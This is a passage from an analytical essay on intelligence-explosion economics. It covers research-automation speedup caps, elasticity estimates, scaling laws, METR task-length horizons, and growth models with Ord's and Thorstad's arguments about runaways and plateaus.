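where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 2. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth and put ten times as much work into each task. The remaining tasks are also only a tenth of the total, and the others take no time at all. Multiplying the two effects gives a cap of 100 times what the same people could do alone. At 99 per cent automation the cap is 10,000 times.

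| Automated share | Cap at σ = 0 | Cap at σ = 0.5 | Cap at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

Real companies don't have unlimited computing power. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.5 and measures everything in units of the human workforce, so an AI labour supply of 10 does as much work as ten times the human staff.

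| AI labour | Research capacity at 90% automation | Research capacity at 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 926 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 5,050 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10,000 |

At 90 per cent automation, raising AI labour from 1,000 to 10,000 achieves very little. But when AI labour is only 10, automating more tasks achieves almost nothing, because the same AI workers are spread more thinly. Tadepalli calls increases in AI labour "efficiency" and wider automation "capability". A software-driven explosion needs both to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

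Even with a speedup capped at 100-fold, a laboratory could do in a year the research that would previously have taken it a century, provided nothing else limited its work.

The cap also rises as automation spreads. Tadepalli estimates how fast it rises using METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, which raises the cap about sixfold at σ = 0.5. METR's 2026 update put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, though some of this growth came from larger training runs rather than better software.

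The estimate assumes that long tasks are the hard ones. None of the tasks behind it took people more than 18.5 hours, and METR's tasks usually have a clear scope and automatic scoring. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had trouble judging which ideas were worth pursuing. If people are still needed for that, the cap could stay low even as AI completes longer programming jobs.

Tadepalli assumes that humans will always have to do some tasks. If AI could do all of them, this cap would disappear. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which could limit research even if AI did every task.

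### Evidence on how replaceable the inputs are

The cap depends heavily on σ. At 90 per cent automation, the cap is 10 if σ is 0 and more than 750,000 if σ is 0.83, the lowest and highest values that Tadepalli considers. Nobody has estimated σ for AI and human researchers. Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from a model of AI and economic growth, and two similar models use 0.5 and 0.67. All three values are based on how readily machines replace workers in the wider economy.

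*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on experiments, using 27 yearly observations in total from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies can easily substitute computing power for employees, they should have responded by using far more of it per employee.

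Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that enough AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. But AI models grew so much that an experiment close to the size of the latest model became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

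The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power each company used for training. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn the result could be badly wrong. The staff figures also include employees who aren't researchers.

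Jones cites a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Inputs were complementary in all of them, and in the typical field they combined roughly as a harmonic mean. This evidence is indirect because the study varied the people on a team, not the machines. Jones also notes that computers can run in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, but understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

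Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find a similar pattern in American economic history, with most of the benefit of machines coming from using them for more tasks rather than from improving them at old ones. In their model, if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, 87 per cent of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. But they assume that tasks are complementary, and they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated and when, so the figure is not independent evidence about σ.

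Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on AI research inconclusive and suggest that companies run experiments that give teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If the two inputs matter equally and doubling both would double progress, the answers could be used to estimate σ.

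| Inputs doubled | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Computing power only | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Managers would find it hard to tell 1.33 from 1.41, even though the first implies a ceiling and the second implies none. A larger change in inputs would make the difference easier to see. With 100 times the researchers and the same computing power, progress would be about twice as fast at σ = 0.5 and ten times as fast at σ = 1.

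## What extra computing power has bought, and when growth feeds on itself

Managers can only guess what more computing power would bring. But developers have published results for models trained and run with very different amounts of it, so the returns so far can be measured.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and developers call its average prediction error the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of the computing power spent on training:

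loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 per cent. If all of the loss is reducible, as this formula assumes, halving it takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

But no model could predict text perfectly, because most sentences can continue in several ways. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind therefore gave the loss a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

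loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the best use of a larger budget is to increase both. The part of the loss above 1.69 then falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute instead of a million times.

Part of this difference comes from the point from which loss is measured. A fall in loss from 2.69 to 2.19 is a 19 per cent reduction when measured from zero, but a 50 per cent reduction when measured from the floor of 1.69.

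How developers use the compute also matters. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it was trained on more than four times as much text and outperformed Gopher.

Thorstad points out that a power law of this kind gives less than the proportional growth that Chalmers's argument depends on, and that it allows a single input to become a bottleneck. In the 2022 formula, for example, enlarging the model does not reduce the last term if text is scarce.

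If capability is measured as the inverse of the error, its elasticity with respect to training compute is 0.05 by the first formula and about 0.15 by the second, so by either one it grows much more slowly than compute. But the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy, so it would hardly change if a model learned to get the one crucial step of a proof right.

### More computing power per question

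Developers can also spend more on each question after training. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it reported these results on a mathematics competition for American school students:

| Attempts per problem | How the final answer was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only one answer | 74% |
| 64 | Most common answer | 83% |
| 1,000 | Best answer according to a trained scorer | 93% |

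The error rate fell from 26 to 17 per cent with 64 times as many attempts, an elasticity of about 0.10. With 1,000 attempts it fell to 7 per cent, an elasticity of 0.19. Measuring performance by the odds of success instead of the inverse error rate raises these elasticities only to 0.13 and 0.22. OpenAI's o3 gained about as little from extra computing power on ARC-AGI, so returns to repeated attempts look sublinear on each of the usual scales.

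### The length of tasks that agents can finish

METR measures AI agents on a scale with no fixed maximum. It times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the agent has even odds of success.

| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
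|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week |

All but the last figure come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which also gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That model completed so many of METR's tasks that there were few failures to show where its limit lay. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

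To compare this with growth in resources, we need to decide which resources to count. Genewein and colleagues put growth in the computing power of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the past decade. They estimate that "effective compute", which also counts better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. In January 2026 METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023. Dividing the logarithms of these growth rates gives rough elasticities:

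| Doubling time of task length | Growth per year | Elasticity, training compute | Elasticity, effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (whole record) | 3.6 times | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| 3.6 months (latest) | 10 times | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The same agents therefore show sublinear, proportional or superlinear scaling, depending on the period and on what counts as a resource. The calculation is crude because it uses one growth rate of compute for all three periods and attributes to compute the gains from other improvements. One such improvement, training on automatically scored tasks, has raised performance in coding and mathematics a lot.

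Task length also grows quickly for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. Suppose a task has many steps, the agent is equally likely to get each step right, and one mistake ruins the whole task.

| Success rate per step | Steps at which the whole task has even odds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |
| 100% | Unlimited |

A small gain in accuracy, from 99 to 99.9 per cent, makes the task length ten times as great. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system does the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. It could still learn slowly or lack creativity.

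### Messier work

Results from inside companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March 2026, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The task length at which agents succeed half the time in this work is therefore a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tests.

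Success also varied by kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that task lengths in real work are growing much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. The comparison is imperfect, since staff may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, but it is evidence against treating the chart as a measure of everything an AI researcher does.

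METR's own update also supports this. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Points on an index and the price of a score

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each tenfold increase comes with about one year's gain in points, so scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute.

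But when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of task length. At that rate, 14 points a year means task length grows sevenfold a year, and its elasticity with respect to effective compute is about 0.84. Steady growth on the index therefore looks strongly sublinear relative to compute when measured in points, but only slightly sublinear when measured in hours. The data give no reason to treat either measure as the true scale of capability.

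Prices have fallen even faster than task lengths have grown. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

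Falling prices don't contradict the low returns to extra computing per question, because they raise the score a given budget can buy without changing how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a system's score rises 10 points each time its operator spends ten times as much. If prices then fall 13-fold in a year, the same budget buys about 11 more points, but each further point still requires the same percentage increase in spending.

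### Better algorithms

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, better hardware multiplies the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5, spending grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Other estimates put algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, which would double the total.

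A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives an unusually clean measure of progress, because the hardware and the target are fixed and only the method can improve. Since May 2024 contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain made through 82 successive improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates that each one per cent of extra speed took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed.

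METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. METR estimates that each one per cent takes about $2,500 of human work, so people would have done better with $10,000. On budgets below roughly $3,000, the best agents achieved more than people would have for the same money. These models are older than GPT-6, so the comparison may already be out of date.

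Computing power may have contributed to improvements even when the hardware was held fixed, because people tested their ideas on computers. If researchers need more experiments to find each improvement, some of what looks like algorithmic progress is a delayed effect of computing power.

### Where extra computing power may help little

Extra computing power may also improve some abilities more than others. Much of the recent progress has come from training on answers that a program can check. Ord thinks performance may plateau on work that no program can score, even with unlimited computing power.

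Extra reasoning could have a similar limit. A model might make 100 mistakes, 70 of them because it misreads pictures. If longer reasoning removed half of the other 30 but none of the visual ones, 85 would remain, and no amount of such reasoning could bring the total below 70. Using computing power to train the model to see better could still reduce the visual mistakes.

### When growth feeds on itself

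So far, resources have come from outside. In an intelligence explosion, capability also speeds up its own growth. The simplest model makes the rate of growth a power of capability:

rate of growth = k × capability^p

The constant k sets the unit of time. With k and the starting capability both equal to 1, capability develops as follows:

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
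| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | Infinite |
| 10 | 36 | About 22,000 | |

With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. With p = 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is exponential growth. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. Capability then grows roughly as the square of time, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling, but it never stops growing.

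For any p above 1, growth reaches infinity in finite time, though it takes longer the closer p is to 1. In the same units, the time is 1/(p − 1), which is 10 for p = 1.1 and 100 for p = 1.01.

Economists derive p from two effects. When twice as many researchers work at once, they get in one another's way, so progress speeds up only by a factor of 2^λ, with λ at most 1. Each doubling of the technology also makes the next ideas harder to find, which slows percentage growth by a factor of 2^β. If AI systems do all the research, and making them twice as efficient allows twice as many to run on the same chips, then

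p = 1 + λ − β

Growth explodes if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in efficiency, which increases the number of researchers but not their intelligence.

Sublinear scaling does not by itself prevent such an explosion. Suppose effective compute grows with p = 1.2 and capability is its square root. Capability then grows with an exponent of 1.4, which is still above 1. If effective compute grew with p = 0.8, the exponent for capability would be 0.6. Changing the scale in this way moves the exponent further from 1 but never to the other side of it. Even on a logarithmic scale, a quantity that reaches infinity does so at the same moment. A bounded scale, such as the percentage of correct answers, cannot reach infinity.

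A weak link inside the loop does matter. For example, p would be lower if smarter machines were only slightly better at research.

### Conditions for a runaway

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) turn the simple equation into conditions that companies could check. If capability always grows at least as fast as a constant times capability to the power p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite by a calculable date. If p is at most 1 and the constant stays bounded, capability never becomes infinite.

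They add that when each gain depends on powers of compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, a runaway requires the exponents of compute and efficiency to add up to more than 1. Reinvested profits can drive a runaway only if capital produces new capital more than proportionally and the stock of capital has passed a threshold. Limits on electricity, memory and data transmission can rule out a runaway. They suggest that operators estimate p from their own records and cap power or computing when p gets too high.

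The conditions follow from the equations, but the proposed measurement doesn't work. Jafari and colleagues define capability by how close a system's errors are to the unavoidable minimum on each test. A system that reached every minimum would have a finite score, so capability can't go to infinity on this scale.

The measured exponent also depends on where the scale has its zero, although they say it doesn't. Suppose a capability grows exponentially, so that p is 1, and we add 9 to every score. When the new score is 10, the old one is 1. A 1 per cent rise in the new score then goes with a 10 per cent rise in its speed of growth, so an operator would measure an exponent of 10, which could trigger an emergency shutdown even though only the scale had changed.

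### How long each round takes

Ord's main objection is that such equations treat improvement as smooth. AI systems improve in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test each successor before it can contribute to the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

Suppose each generation's capability equals the previous generation's capability plus the square of that capability. If the first generation has a capability of 1, the next five have capabilities of 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. At six months per generation, reaching 3.3 million takes two and a half years. The smooth equation with p = 2 would reach infinity in the first six months.

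Growth in rounds of fixed length can be very fast, but it can't reach infinity by any given date, because only finitely many rounds fit before then. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Lengths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, while lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit. Ord proves that when the total length is finite, reaching infinity requires only that the gains add up without limit, even if each gain is smaller than the last.

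Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. AI systems can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI better, so they would soon run out of improvements.

Ord therefore expects any explosion to have three phases. Growth first speeds up as machines take over work from people and shorten each round. It then settles into a fast exponential once the rounds can't get much shorter, and finally levels off. A lack of training data or the limits of silicon chips might stop growth far below anything like perfect intelligence.

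Ord stresses that none of this makes rapid progress safe. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Early signs of feedback

Measurements of one company suggest that some feedback has begun. Scores for Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which summarises an 11-week study by METR. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance.

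Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

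Computing power may deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, separates the compute that trains a final model from the compute that researchers use for experiments. One model he uses is

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, making progress 1.9 times as fast would take 3.2 times as much labour if research compute stayed fixed, or 1.9 times as much of each if both grew together. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to pay for more experiments, and estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

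Even a well-measured speed-up would not show whether growth will run away. Ord shows that this depends on how returns behave at every later level of capability, so a p above 1 over a short period is only limited evidence of runaway growth. For example, growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months look explosive, but a curve that continued this way would not reach infinity in finite time.

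### Thorstad's case and the expected plateau

An intelligence explosion would need fast growth over many orders of magnitude, and Thorstad argues that people who predict one have not supported such a strong assumption. A good fit to recent data doesn't show that growth will last. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population data, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

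Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, and the industry kept up its pace only by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself.

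The chip figures support him less than they seem to. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, so they rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years. An 18-fold increase in research was enough to sustain this growth. If machines had done the research and their number had grown in step with transistor counts, the workforce would also have grown three-million-fold. In the growth equation, β is only about a fifth of λ, which puts p above 1.

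That calculation assumes that the supply of researchers is the only limit on progress. But new chips also need mines, factories and power plants, and one slow process can hold up the rest. Such delays would keep Ord's generation times from shrinking. The record in chips therefore supports Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks better than his argument about the exhaustion of ideas.

Genewein and colleagues agree with him that sustained growth towards infinity is a strong assumption and that friction usually stops it early. But they think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems working together count. Developers can copy an AI and everything it has learned, run the copies faster and let them share experience directly. These advantages grow with computing power, while the human brain stays the same.

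Their projections show large gains even without runaway growth. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for another decade, it would rise by a factor of ten billion. That would be enough to replace each copy of today's AI running now with more copies than there are people. If investment stopped growing and the cost of a fixed AI workload only fell to a quarter of its level each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

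Extra copies don't necessarily make a group more intelligent, and a million agents that all misjudge which ideas are worth pursuing may waste a million times the effort. The argument is most convincing for work that many copies can share and check, such as mathematics, where AI has already surpassed the best human results on some famous problems. Thorstad doubts that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That is compatible with these results, and with machines that are better than people at most things and improve steadily.
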